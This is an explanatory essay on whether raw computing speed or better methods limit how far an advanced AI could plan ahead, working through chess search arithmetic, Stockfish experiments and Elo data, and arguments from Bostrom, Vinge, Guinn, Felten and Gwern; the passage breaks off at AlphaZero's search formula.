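# Does computing speed or solution quality limit how far advanced AI can plan ahead?

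## What planning ahead means, and how speed differs from solution quality

Planning ahead means working out what would follow from each of several possible actions before taking one. People do this in their heads or on paper, and chess programs do it by trying out sequences of moves. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much further ahead a very advanced system could plan than people can. Some point to the speed of hardware. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for a LessWrong forum reading group that summarises a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Others think the quality of a system's methods matters far more than its speed, and some suspect that the main limit lies in the world, so neither faster hardware nor better methods would help much.

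Suppose a firm's board must choose a strategy for the next ten years, and it owns a machine that reasons exactly as its best analyst does, but a million times faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023), a set of reading notes, repeats Bostrom's figure that such a speed-up would fit a millennium of intellectual work into one working day. This is roughly right if the machine never rests, since eight hours times a million is about 913 years. By evening the board has nine centuries of analysis, but it has the same sales figures as in the morning, and its rivals have not yet made most of the decisions on which the strategy depends. If the analyst misunderstands the customers, the machine has repeated that mistake throughout its analysis. It is therefore unclear how much further ahead the board can now see.

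### Predicting, planning and carrying out

"Seeing ahead" covers several activities that can occur separately. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse two hundred years from now is making a prediction but has no decision to make. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead a forecast stays more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the long-run average. Suppose a firm's sales have grown by an average of 3 per cent a year, so the baseline forecast is 3 per cent for every future year. An analyst might beat that baseline for the next two years. If the analyst's forecasts are no more accurate than the baseline by the fifth year, the prediction horizon for sales is less than five years, even if the analyst's spreadsheet has detailed figures for later years.

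Planning means comparing the consequences of different options before acting. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead an agent looks when it compares them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vinge (1993) described planning as the human ability to take the world into one's head and run "what if's" there. He argued that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which must try each design out in the world.

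A planning horizon can be longer than the prediction horizon. The board may sensibly compare a ten-year lease with a purchase even though its sales forecasts beat the average for only the first few years. It can use the average for the later years, and one option may still come out clearly ahead. But it cannot choose well between two strategies that differ only in how they would exploit a particular market change in year eight. A planning horizon can also be shorter than the prediction horizon. A shopkeeper may know when Christmas falls and how much trade it brings, and still order stock from week to week.

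An agent can complete a long task without planning far ahead. Someone can walk across a country by following signposts, with no plan beyond the next village, and a firm can complete a ten-year programme by reviewing it each quarter and never looking more than a year ahead. Such work requires making few mistakes, and noticing and fixing the ones that occur. Researchers who test AI systems report a *task time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A long task time horizon is weak evidence of a long planning horizon, because the system may have finished a week's work one sensible step at a time.

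Much of the dispute is about how quickly the work of planning grows as the planner looks further ahead. Suppose that the board makes one strategic decision a year and has three options each time. It has 3 possible plans to compare for one year ahead, 9 for two years, 27 for three years, and 59,049 for ten years. This growth is exponential because every further step multiplies the total by the same number. A logarithm does the reverse and gives the number of multiplications needed to reach a given total. In base 10, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1,000,000 is 6. If each further step makes the work ten times larger, a machine that does a million times more work in the same time can plan only six steps further. If each step only doubles the work, it gains about twenty steps, because twenty doublings make 1,048,576. Planning in the real world may not require this much work, since a planner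 that can discard most options early never has to examine all 59,049 plans.

### Clock speed, parallel work and compute

The board's machine is "a million times faster", but that phrase could refer to more than one kind of speed. A processor's clock speed is the number of ticks it makes per second. How fast an AI model reasons depends on clock speed, but also on how many operations each step takes and how long data takes to travel between chips. A larger model usually reasons more slowly on the same hardware, even at the same clock speed. An operator can also choose to run many copies of a model at a modest pace or fewer copies that each answer sooner.

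Here, *computing speed* is the number of steps a system carries out one after another in a given time. *Compute* is the total number of operations it performs, whether one after another or in parallel. A thousand identical computers running in parallel have a thousand times the compute of one, but the same computing speed.

The distinction matters because only some work can be split among processors. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the limits and consequences of faster computation, gives the clearest account. Adding N numbers on one processor takes time proportional to N. With N processors, pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, then pairs of those results, and so on until one total remains. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions either way, but the parallel method finishes in three rounds. For 1,024 numbers, it does 1,023 additions in ten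 rounds. The parallel method uses just as much compute but takes less time, because many of the additions can run at the same time.

The motion of three stars that attract one another has to be calculated in sequence, because each day's positions depend on the previous day's. In steps of one day, ten years of motion take about 3,650 steps, and extra processors cannot start on year nine until year eight is finished. Sandberg calls the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before the critical path. Parallel machines save time where the critical path grows more slowly than the total amount of computation, but they can never finish sooner than the critical path allows. This limit is the reason for Amdahl's law, which describes how little extra processors help once the part of a task that cannot be split dominates.

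Suppose, for illustration, that the firm's strategy review takes 100 hours on one processor, and that 10 of those hours consist of steps that must follow one another. A thousand processors can finish the other 90 hours of work in under six minutes, so the review takes a little more than 10 hours. A million processors still need 10 hours, because adding processors doesn't shorten the sequential steps. One processor running a million times faster would finish the whole review in about a third of a second.

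Planning usually involves both parallel and sequential work. If the board wants to test a thousand strategies, each simulated over forty quarters, a thousand processors can take one strategy each, and the comparison takes only as long as a single simulation. But within each simulation, the thirtieth quarter can't be computed until the twenty-ninth is finished. Parallel hardware therefore lets the board consider more strategies in the same time, but simulating any one of them further ahead takes more sequential steps, unless someone finds a way to skip some.

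Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence, because enough parallelism can always supply more of it. He argued that pattern recognition needs a large memory and a good way of finding things in it. The claim about parallelism is reasonable for retrieval, since a thousand processors can each search a thousandth of the memory. It fails for the three stars, and for any chain of reasoning in which each conclusion is a premise of the next.

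Machines of either sort could be much faster. Sandberg estimated that computers switch about a hundred thousand times more slowly than ordinary matter permits. Very fast computers must be small, because light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond and no signal between the parts can go faster. But nothing in physics makes the board's machine absurd, and the doubts about its usefulness have other grounds.

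### Bostrom's three forms and Vinge's dog

Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect might far surpass the human one, and most later writers have kept his names for them. Chen's notes define each one. A *speed superintelligence* can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The reading-group post compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

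The same post compares the speed and collective forms. A collective must divide the task into parts, has communication overhead, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together are only a little quicker than one. So it seems that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can, at least as well. The post considers one exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches within a group, but discounts it because a single fast system could adopt varied approaches one after another.

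Faster thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times human speed. It watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. Such a mind could think at length about every event but could not make it happen faster. To learn from the results of a ten-year strategy, it would have to wait ten years, which would feel to it like a hundred thousand.

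Vinge drew a similar line two decades before Bostrom. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and held that "strong superhumanity" would be something profoundly different, though he found it hard to say what. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh used the example of a dog to argue against the idea of runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence. Proponents of that idea point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and that its lead doubles about every two years. Walsh replied that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. A dog has no procedure for representing the rules or weighing a move, and running its existing procedures faster does not create one. Walsh added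 that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he saw no clear reason to think that a higher clock speed could replace them.

This refutes the claim that speed alone always suffices, but it carries less weight against a fast *human* mind, which the board's machine has. People can write things down, study their own mistakes and invent new procedures, so a person with a thousand spare years might well come back with better methods as well as more conclusions. Vinge partly conceded this in an aside, which Walsh does not address, that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed. In the terms of Bostrom's chapter, the three forms differ in their *direct reach*, the tasks each is good at as it stands, but share the same *indirect reach*, because any of them could eventually build the others. Neither term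 covers how long that would take, or whether it would happen before the board has to decide.

### Every task faster, or one task possible at last

If fast minds can eventually become better ones, a quality superintelligence might just be a radically faster mind. A participant in the reading group raised this possibility. People can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, though very slowly, so in principle they can solve every problem that a computer can solve.

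Another participant answered by comparing improvements instead of finished minds. As a system's speed rises smoothly, the time it needs for every fixed task falls smoothly too, so doubling the speed halves the time. But if the quality of its methods rises smoothly, the time for some tasks can suddenly drop sharply while other tasks get no faster. The participant's example was an approximation algorithm, which finds an answer provably close to the best one when finding the best would take too long.

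The task in the example is to find a cut in a graph that comes within 15 per cent of the largest possible. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. A cut divides the points into two groups, and its size is the number of lines between the groups. If four points form a square, each joined to its two neighbours, then putting opposite corners in the same group makes all four lines connect the two groups, so the largest cut has size four. In a ring of five points, at most four of the five lines can connect the two groups.

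For small graphs, one can try every division. But each additional point doubles the number of divisions, and a graph of a thousand points has more than 10 to the power of 300 of them. A machine a million times faster can handle only about twenty more points this way. A much faster method is to toss a coin to decide which side each point goes on. On average, half of all the lines then cross, so the expected size of the cut is at least half of the maximum. For a long time, no fast method had a substantially better guarantee. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found one whose cuts reach, on average, at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible size.

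The method immediately made it practicable to guarantee a cut within 15 per cent of the maximum, which had been hopeless before. It did not help anyone who needed only half the maximum, since flipping coins was already good enough for that, or anyone who needed 95 per cent. Faster chips have never had such an uneven effect across different quality requirements.

*Solution quality* can therefore mean how good an answer a method gives for a fixed amount of compute. The participant saw the same split in machine learning, where some changes lower the error a system can reach and others let it reach a similar error sooner. The participant wondered how much of the field's progress was of the first kind. For the board, more speed means that the analyst can carry the usual reasoning further or apply it to more options. Higher quality might mean that the analyst can dismiss most options without examining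 them, or answer a question that the usual reasoning could not have settled in nine centuries.

### Where the distinction blurs

Deadlines are the most common case in which speed is hard to distinguish from solution quality. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, but useful if a machine four times as fast computes it in twelve hours. Sandberg lists this among the benefits of faster computation, which lets more tasks finish in the time available. Because a gradual gain in speed can also make a task suddenly feasible, suddenness alone doesn't show that solution quality has improved. The effect of speed is easier to predict, since anyone who knows the old running time can calculate how much faster the machine must be. A better method changes the running time by an amount that varies from task to task, and Sandberg observes that predicting a theoretical insight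 is often as hard as having it.

To a user, some improvements in method look like faster hardware because the answer arrives sooner. His example is the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that breaks a signal into its component frequencies. It reduced the work for N data points from roughly N squared operations to roughly N times the logarithm of N, a saving of about 100 times for a thousand points and about 50,000 times for a million. This saving grows with the size of the problem, whereas a chip that is 100 times faster gives the same speedup on everything. One member of the reading group noted that when the faster algorithm is searching through possible designs or plans, the result may be hard to tell from an improvement in quality.

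Speed can improve accuracy by allowing a method to be run more times. If a method answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer from 11 runs is right about 75 per cent of the time, and from 101 runs about 98 per cent. The reading group discussed a similar trade-off in clinical trials, where a crude statistical design may reach as sound a conclusion as a cleverer one by enrolling more patients.

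The arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. Another commenter described a worker who fails at one type of task in twenty, but fails at it every time, so repeating the task doesn't help. The board's machine is likely to have errors of both sorts. Repeated runs will average out calculation slips and chance variation between simulations, but if the market model wrongly assumes that customers will stay loyal when prices rise, a million runs will all share that error. Even where averaging works, it takes many trials, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. A million times more trials make the error only a thousand times smaller.

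One participant in the reading group imagined receiving a ridiculously fast universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, from a "Dark Lord" and passing it on to a monkey. The monkey would have a fair idea of what it wanted, chiefly bananas, but no idea how to use the machine to get it. The participant expected to do somewhat better, but thought that a person's limited ability to find the right algorithm for a real problem would still matter a great deal. The thought experiment separates carrying out a procedure from finding one. The claim that people can solve every computable problem is true only in the sense that they could carry out the right procedure if they had it.

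In principle, a very fast machine could also find the procedure by trying every short program in turn and keeping whichever one works. But there are about 10 to the power of 30 programs of just 100 binary digits, and a millionfold speed-up only lets the search cover programs about 20 digits longer, the equivalent of two or three typed characters. The search also needs a quick way to test whether a program has worked. In a chess problem, the machine can check whether the moves lead to mate, but the only complete test of a ten-year strategy takes ten years.

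The most thorough attempt to reduce solution quality to speed is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They equate Bostrom's speed superintelligence with the clock speed of processors and his collective superintelligence with massive parallelism. They find quality superintelligence "not well defined" and presume that it emerges when speed and parallelism pass certain thresholds. Their reason is universality. Many simple kinds of computing system can solve only restricted classes of problem, but a system past a certain threshold can compute anything that any other computer can. Even a grid of cells, each of which stores almost nothing and reacts only to its immediate neighbours, can simulate an arbitrarily complex machine if there are enough cells. Past that threshold, a system is limited by its total resources rather than by the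 sophistication of its individual units.

Barak and Edelman think that something similar happened to people. Language, printing and the internet allowed many people to combine their work, and the economy grew about ten-thousandfold even though people still had the brains of hunter-gatherers. They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he came later and had more to build on, not necessarily because he was cleverer.

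Universality doesn't fully support the conclusion they draw from it here. It concerns what a system can compute with unlimited time and memory, not what it can compute by a deadline. The coin-tossing method and the method of Goemans and Williamson can run on the same laptop, which is as universal as any computer, yet their answers differ greatly in quality after the same hour. The monkey's machine is universal too. Their suggestion is more persuasive as an account of where good methods come from. They observe that in current AI the amount of computation during learning largely determines performance. Compute used in training can therefore improve a system's later answers without increasing the compute needed to produce them, much as years of practice improve an analyst's quick judgements. Some solution quality comes from this earlier compute, and how much does so differs from one problem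 to another.

Some writers argue that each further step ahead multiplies the computation or precision of measurement a plan needs, so even a millionfold speed-up adds only a few steps. Others reply that better evaluation, useful abstraction and sound judgement extend foresight far more than speed does, or that a few extra steps can be very valuable. Barak and Edelman expect even better methods to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because they regard the world as chaotic.

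## Why searching further ahead costs exponentially more

Chess is the usual example in this dispute because its rules are exact and anyone can count the options. The *branching factor* is the average number of options that a search must consider at each step. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Branching Factor* puts it at 35 to 38 legal moves per chess position. Chess programmers call a move by one player a *ply*. With a branching factor of 35, a program that tries every move and every reply has to examine 1,225 positions to look two plies ahead, 42,875 for three and about 1.5 million for four.

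### How much depth a faster machine buys

Suppose a program looks d plies ahead and the branching factor is b. The number of positions at the end of all those sequences is N = b^d. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log N = d × log b, and so

d = log N / log b

If a machine examines s times as many positions in the same time, it can search log s / log b plies deeper, where b is the number of options at each turn. This gain doesn't depend on how deep it could already search. With 35 options, a thousandfold speed-up adds about 1.9 plies. A millionfold speed-up, like that of the firm's machine over its best analyst, adds about 3.9, or roughly two more moves for each player.

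A search usually has to stop long before checkmate, so the program needs an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores a position without searching further. A crude one adds up the value of each side's pieces. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player always picks their own best move.

A program can get the same answer with much less work. Suppose White has fully examined one move and found that it leads to an even game. White then starts on another move and finds that Black's first reply wins a queen. White can skip Black's other 34 replies, because this move is already worse than the first. Programmers call this shortcut *alpha-beta pruning*. It never makes the final choice worse, but the work it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Pruning saves nothing if the worst move always comes first. If the best move always comes first,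 the program examines only about the square root of b^d positions, as though each position had 5.9 options instead of 35, and a thousandfold speed-up then adds about 3.9 plies.

Modern programs also skip or barely examine moves that look unpromising, without proving that those moves are bad. If this leaves two options per position, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program search about 10 plies deeper.

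| Options left per position | Extra plies from a thousandfold speed-up | Extra plies from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move) | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 5.9 (ideal alpha-beta pruning) | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 34.1 |

The best current programs are close to the bottom row. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the developers of the chess program Stockfish, lists how many positions each version searched from the start of the game. Stockfish 17 reached a depth of 50 after searching 423 million positions, or about 1.5 options per ply. A complete search to that depth would cover about 10 to the power of 77 positions. Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49.

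The program searches only a few promising lines to these depths or beyond and cuts most others short, so it can still overlook a strong move that looks bad at first.

### Guinn's argument

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, turned this arithmetic into a general argument about advanced AI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, so a more intelligent agent is one that does this better.
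2. Computing capacity will keep growing exponentially. Guinn grants this for the sake of argument.
3. In most planning, the number of possible futures multiplies with each step ahead.
4. Exponential growth in computing capacity therefore brings at most linear growth in foresight.
5. So a machine with vastly more computing capacity than a person may be only slightly better at predicting and planning, if it is better at all.

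Guinn also argues for this conclusion from chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. He argues that neural networks don't avoid the problem, because a network's performance levels off as training continues and adding layers eventually stops helping. But a plateau in one network doesn't show that a larger one, trained on more data, would stop at the same level. The image-recognition paper he cites on layers is best known for a design that made much deeper networks workable.

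Linear growth in planning depth does follow from branching if the branching factor stays the same, but the conclusion also requires that growth to be slow, which the logarithm doesn't guarantee. Suppose compute doubles every two years. A planner that must consider 35 options per step gains one step roughly every ten years, while one that has narrowed them to 1.5 gains more than eight in the same time. Both grow linearly, but with a billion times more compute, the first gains about 6 steps and the second about 51. How much further a planner can look with extra compute therefore depends heavily on its method.

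Also, the formula gives only how far ahead an agent looks, whereas the premise about cognition concerns how well it chooses. A player who sees two plies further may choose the same move as before, or may notice a checkmate that decides the game. Guinn tried to measure how search depth affects the quality of choices with an experiment.

### The Stockfish experiment

Guinn had Stockfish play 100 games against itself and stopped each one after 20 moves to get 100 different midgame positions. Stockfish then searched each position many times, with a different limit on how many positions it could examine. The limits were powers of two up to 2^34, or about 17 billion positions, and the largest search took around four hours. Guinn judged the smaller searches' choices against the three best moves from the largest one.

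Disagreement with the standard fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to pick one of the best moves after examining 2^23 positions, about 8 million, as after 2^30, about a billion. Guinn also compared each search with a search half its size. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each further doubling changed the chosen move about 5 per cent of the time.

One weakness is that the standard comes from the program being tested. If Stockfish's evaluation function undervalues a certain kind of sacrifice, the small and large searches may both miss a winning sacrifice, and this will count as agreement. The experiment therefore measures how soon Stockfish's choice of move stops changing, which may differ from how soon it finds the best move.

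Many chess positions also have several moves that are about equally good, which helps reconcile the two results. There are seven doublings between 2^23 and 2^30. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the move, Stockfish's choice would change at least once in about 30 per cent of positions. Yet agreement with the standard hardly changed, probably because many of the changes were between moves of nearly equal value, and a standard of three moves would often accept both.

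Agreement is also a poor measure of how often a player wins. By Guinn's own estimate, a player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. In a game of 40 moves a side, that is two better moves, and one may be enough to win. With only 100 test positions, an improvement in two or three would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the experiment could miss gains large enough to decide matches.

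Guinn thought his result supported an earlier one by Steenhuisen (2005), who ran the chess program Crafty to a depth of 20 plies. A separate test covered 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. Steenhuisen found that the chance of finding a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game. This is stronger evidence of diminishing returns than Guinn's constant 5 per cent. Both results describe how often a deeper search changes the program's choice of move, but neither shows how many more games the program wins.

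### What longer thinking adds to playing strength

The *Elo rating* is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players gives the expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points gives 76 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent. If every doubling of thinking time added the same number of points, strength would rise with the logarithm of compute, as search depth does.

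Diogo Ferreira estimated in 2013 how a program's rating rises with search depth. Guinn reproduced the graph but preferred his own measure, because when one player wins every game, you can't tell from the winning percentage whether that player is twice as good or a million times as good. This is a fair objection to using winning percentages for matches between a person and Stockfish. It matters less when a program given two seconds plays the same program given one, since the weaker side still scores plenty of points.

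Such matches show that the gains shrink. In *The New Chess World Champion*, a draft from around the start of 2015, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan wrote that doubling the speed had once seemed to add 50 points and now added closer to 30. In *time odds matches*, a later series of tests, the program Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time rose from one second to two, then 47, 44 and 34 from the next three doublings. The gains for Stockfish 14 were 37, 35, 15 and 27, a less regular decline.

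The gain from extra time depends on the length of the games and on how they start. *Useful data* reports matches between Stockfish 14 and the newer Stockfish 17, including some in which Stockfish 14 had four times as long. When Stockfish 17 had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 gained 49 points per doubling of its time from ordinary openings and 62 from openings that deliberately favour one side. When both programs had six times as much time, the gains fell to 26 and 38 points.

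Some of this shrinkage comes from draws. Graham Banks, who tests programs for the rating group CCRL, explained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that the top programs search so deeply that they rarely outsmart one another and draw most of their games from balanced openings, which narrows the gaps between their ratings. In another forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, a participant argued that Elo ratings therefore hide real progress, since a program clearly chooses better moves in an hour than in a second. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* wrote that the shrinkage disappears if the rating counts only wins and losses. There is good evidence of diminishing returns in game results, but weaker evidence of them in the quality of the moves.

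Chess engines can also use extra processors in place of a faster one, because different branches of a search can run in parallel. In an older Stockfish test, a single processor thread gained 218 points when given eight times as much time, while eight threads gained 179 points in the original time. Most of the benefit therefore came from more compute and did not require higher computing speed.

### Thirty years of rising ratings

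In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used the history of computer chess to question the idea of an explosion in machine intelligence. He observed that the best programs' ratings had risen almost in a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might follow the same pattern, with exponential improvements in the designer producing only linear improvements in the designs.

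AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found much the same pattern in the top year-end ratings on the Swedish computer chess list from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, worth about four years of ordinary progress, came in 2008, when the Swedish testers introduced faster hardware just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared. The straight line as a whole likewise combines gains from speed with gains from method, so it can't show what speed alone would have achieved.

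Readers objected that linear growth in Elo ratings is really exponential growth, and Felten addressed this in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating gives a scale, which he called ExpElo, that makes exactly the same predictions from ratios between players' scores instead of differences. Chess programs improved exponentially on that scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because they use equal Elo intervals to divide human players into classes.

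Changing the scale doesn't remove the gap between computing power and results. Felten put the growth in ratings at about 50 points a year, or 1,500 points in 30 years. If 400 Elo points count as a factor of ten, that is about a 5,600-fold improvement. Over the same period, computing power growing at his figure of 60 per cent a year would have risen more than a millionfold. There is less need to argue about scales when measuring foresight, because search depth has a natural unit, the ply.

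Felten also predicted that chess ratings would soon stop rising, since no program can play better than perfectly. He imagined a player who makes a mistake in 1 per cent of positions, or about once every two games of 50 moves. Against a perfect opponent, she would score half the points in her error-free games and at worst nothing in the others. She would therefore score at least 25 per cent overall, which puts her no more than about 200 points below a perfect player. Drawing on research by Regan, he placed the ceiling around 3600. Stockfish was then rated about 3400 and DeepMind's program AlphaZero perhaps 3500, so he expected ratings to flatten within a few years.

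Several lists now rate programs above 3600. Stockfish had about 3650 on CCRL's main list in November 2026, and the fifth-placed program on another list, discussed in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, had 3722 in February 2026. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported a top rating of 4101, but for chess with shuffled starting positions. No single one of these ratings refutes Felten, because each list has its own zero point. For example, Stockfish 14 had 3554 on the Swedish list, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), but 3679 in the sixteen-second trials of *time odds matches*.

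A fairer test compares versions of one program within the same set of matches. Stockfish 9 came out within weeks of Felten's post, and Stockfish 15 in 2022. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 15 was 428 to 514 points stronger in five-second games, depending on the openings. The largest single gain came with a learned evaluation function. Felten's ceiling allowed a gain of about 200 points, so the prediction failed in these short games, where programs have little time and still make mistakes.

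Stockfish 14 did better in slower games. When it had eight minutes against Stockfish 17's one, with small additions per move, 92 per cent of the paired games from ordinary openings ended level. Regan's own estimates of the rating ceiling had ranged from below 3500 to as high as 4000–4500. A correspondence-chess master who commented on Felten's follow-up post proposed a more direct check, which was to switch off a program's access to the exact results available for every position with seven or fewer pieces and count its errors in those positions.

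If ratings do level off near perfect play, that would reflect a limit of chess and would not show that deeper search no longer finds better plans elsewhere, since a firm, for example, has no perfect score to approach.

### When the outcome of each step is uncertain

In chess, each move produces one known position, but a firm that cuts its prices doesn't know how customers and rivals will respond, so it has to consider several possible outcomes for each option. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) works out how much computation this takes. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads to a new situation with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action.

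Their planner has a simulator that can produce a random outcome for any action in any situation. It tries each of k options C times, then does the same from every situation that results, and continues for H steps. Working backwards, it averages the outcomes of each option and keeps the option with the best average. The number of simulated outcomes is roughly

(k × C)^H

If the firm has three options a year and simulates ten market responses to each, every extra year multiplies the work by 30. A five-year search has about 24 million outcomes at the final step, and a six-year search has 729 million. A computer a thousand times faster could search about two years further in the same time. If each option had one certain result, it could search more than six years further.

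Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that, with C and H large enough, this method comes as close as desired to the best possible plan. The work needed doesn't depend on how many situations the world contains, so a market with a trillion possible conditions need not be harder to plan for than one with a thousand. But the work increases the more the distant future matters. If each year's profit counts for 10 per cent less than the previous year's, profits remain worth more than 1 per cent of their face value for 43 years. Simulating 30 outcomes for the first year, 30 more from each of those for the second, and so on for 43 years would take more than 10^63 simulations.

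They also proved that, for some problems, any planner, however clever, that has access only to a simulator needs a number of trials that grows at least as fast as 2^H to guarantee a nearly optimal choice. In a building where each corridor forks in two and a prize lies behind one door after 20 forks, there are about a million doors, with no hints along the way about which is right. Each additional fork doubles the number of doors to check. Real decisions, however, often come with hints that this building lacks.

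### Whether hard problems keep AI close to people

Some critics of AI forecasts have made a broader argument from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes this argument to rebut it. As one example, it cites the writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that chemical modelling remains hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s.

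The first premise in Gwern's reconstruction is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which no known method is guaranteed to find exact answers quickly in every large case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The second premise is that agents can solve such tasks only when they are small, and the third is that even the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Further premises are that solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards, but this is a separate matter from how far an agent can plan.

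Gwern disputed the first premise, replying that results showing a problem is hard generally concern the worst cases. A method that is hopeless on specially constructed problems may still be fast on the ones people actually have. People routinely use solvers for NP-hard logic problems in computer security and theorem proving, and researchers have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities.

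One of his examples is a program Jussi Rintanen reported on in 2012, which translates planning problems into logic. In an airport problem with 13,840 possible actions, it found a plan 85 steps long. Trying every sequence of 85 single actions would have meant checking about 10 to the power of 352 of them. The program could rule out most of these because it had an exact description of what each action does and which actions conflict. Finding a long plan therefore need not require exhaustive search, but ten-year business strategies may not be as tractable, because a firm has no such description of its market.

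Gwern's reply about approximation also weakens the claim that only small problems are solvable. By 2007, researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Closing that gap can take an enormous amount of computation, and a delivery company may gain little from it. The graph-cutting method of Goemans and Williamson likewise gives up exactness for speed. Approximation is less helpful where a small error ruins the plan, as when a chess player overlooks a single reply that forces checkmate.

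On the third premise, Gwern pointed out that complexity classes leave out *constant factors*, the differences in running time that come from hardware and programming rather than problem size. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one is thousands of times faster. He argued that if this speed lets the faster agent handle problems two or ten times as large, its advantage is more than slight.

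How well this reply works depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times as large, and if it grows with the cube, ten times as large. But if each extra step doubles the work, the same speed-up adds only about ten steps, whether the agent could previously manage ten or a thousand. In that case constant factors do not change Guinn's arithmetic, and planning much further ahead requires a lower branching factor or a less exact answer.

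Gwern also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that these limits apply to human brains as well as to computers. A machine could outdo people just by having better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave them, even if it couldn't solve every hard problem efficiently.

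## How better evaluation, abstraction and algorithms extend a plan

The building with 20 forks and a million doors was hard to search because it had no hints. Suppose every fork now has a sign. If the signs are always right, a visitor reaches the prize by reading 20 of them, and an extra fork adds one more sign to read instead of another million doors to check. If each sign is right 99 per cent of the time, a visitor who only follows the signs finds the prize on about 82 per cent of visits. If each sign is right 90 per cent of the time, that falls to about 12 per cent, and the visitor needs to search as well.

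### How an evaluation stands in for search

A chess program's evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops, and each score stands in for all the continuations beyond that point. An exposed king lowers the score, for example, because the king comes under attack in many of those continuations. With a perfect evaluation function, the program could score the position after each legal move and pick the best, so it would never need to search more than one move ahead. The less accurate the scores are, the more the program has to search to make up for their errors.

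*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish evaluated positions in 2016. The program calculated a weighted sum of features its developers had chosen, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish searched through any pending captures and checks before calculating it.

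DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced this sum with a neural network that has two outputs. The *value* estimates the final result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The *policy* gives a probability to each legal move. AlphaZero began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Training pushed the value of each position towards the result of the game it came from, and the policy towards the moves that the search had tried most often. The value of an early position therefore reflects how games with similar positions ended, often dozens of moves later than any search could reach.

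The policy determines which moves the search examines. The search repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest total of two terms. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for a smaller program of the same type:

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

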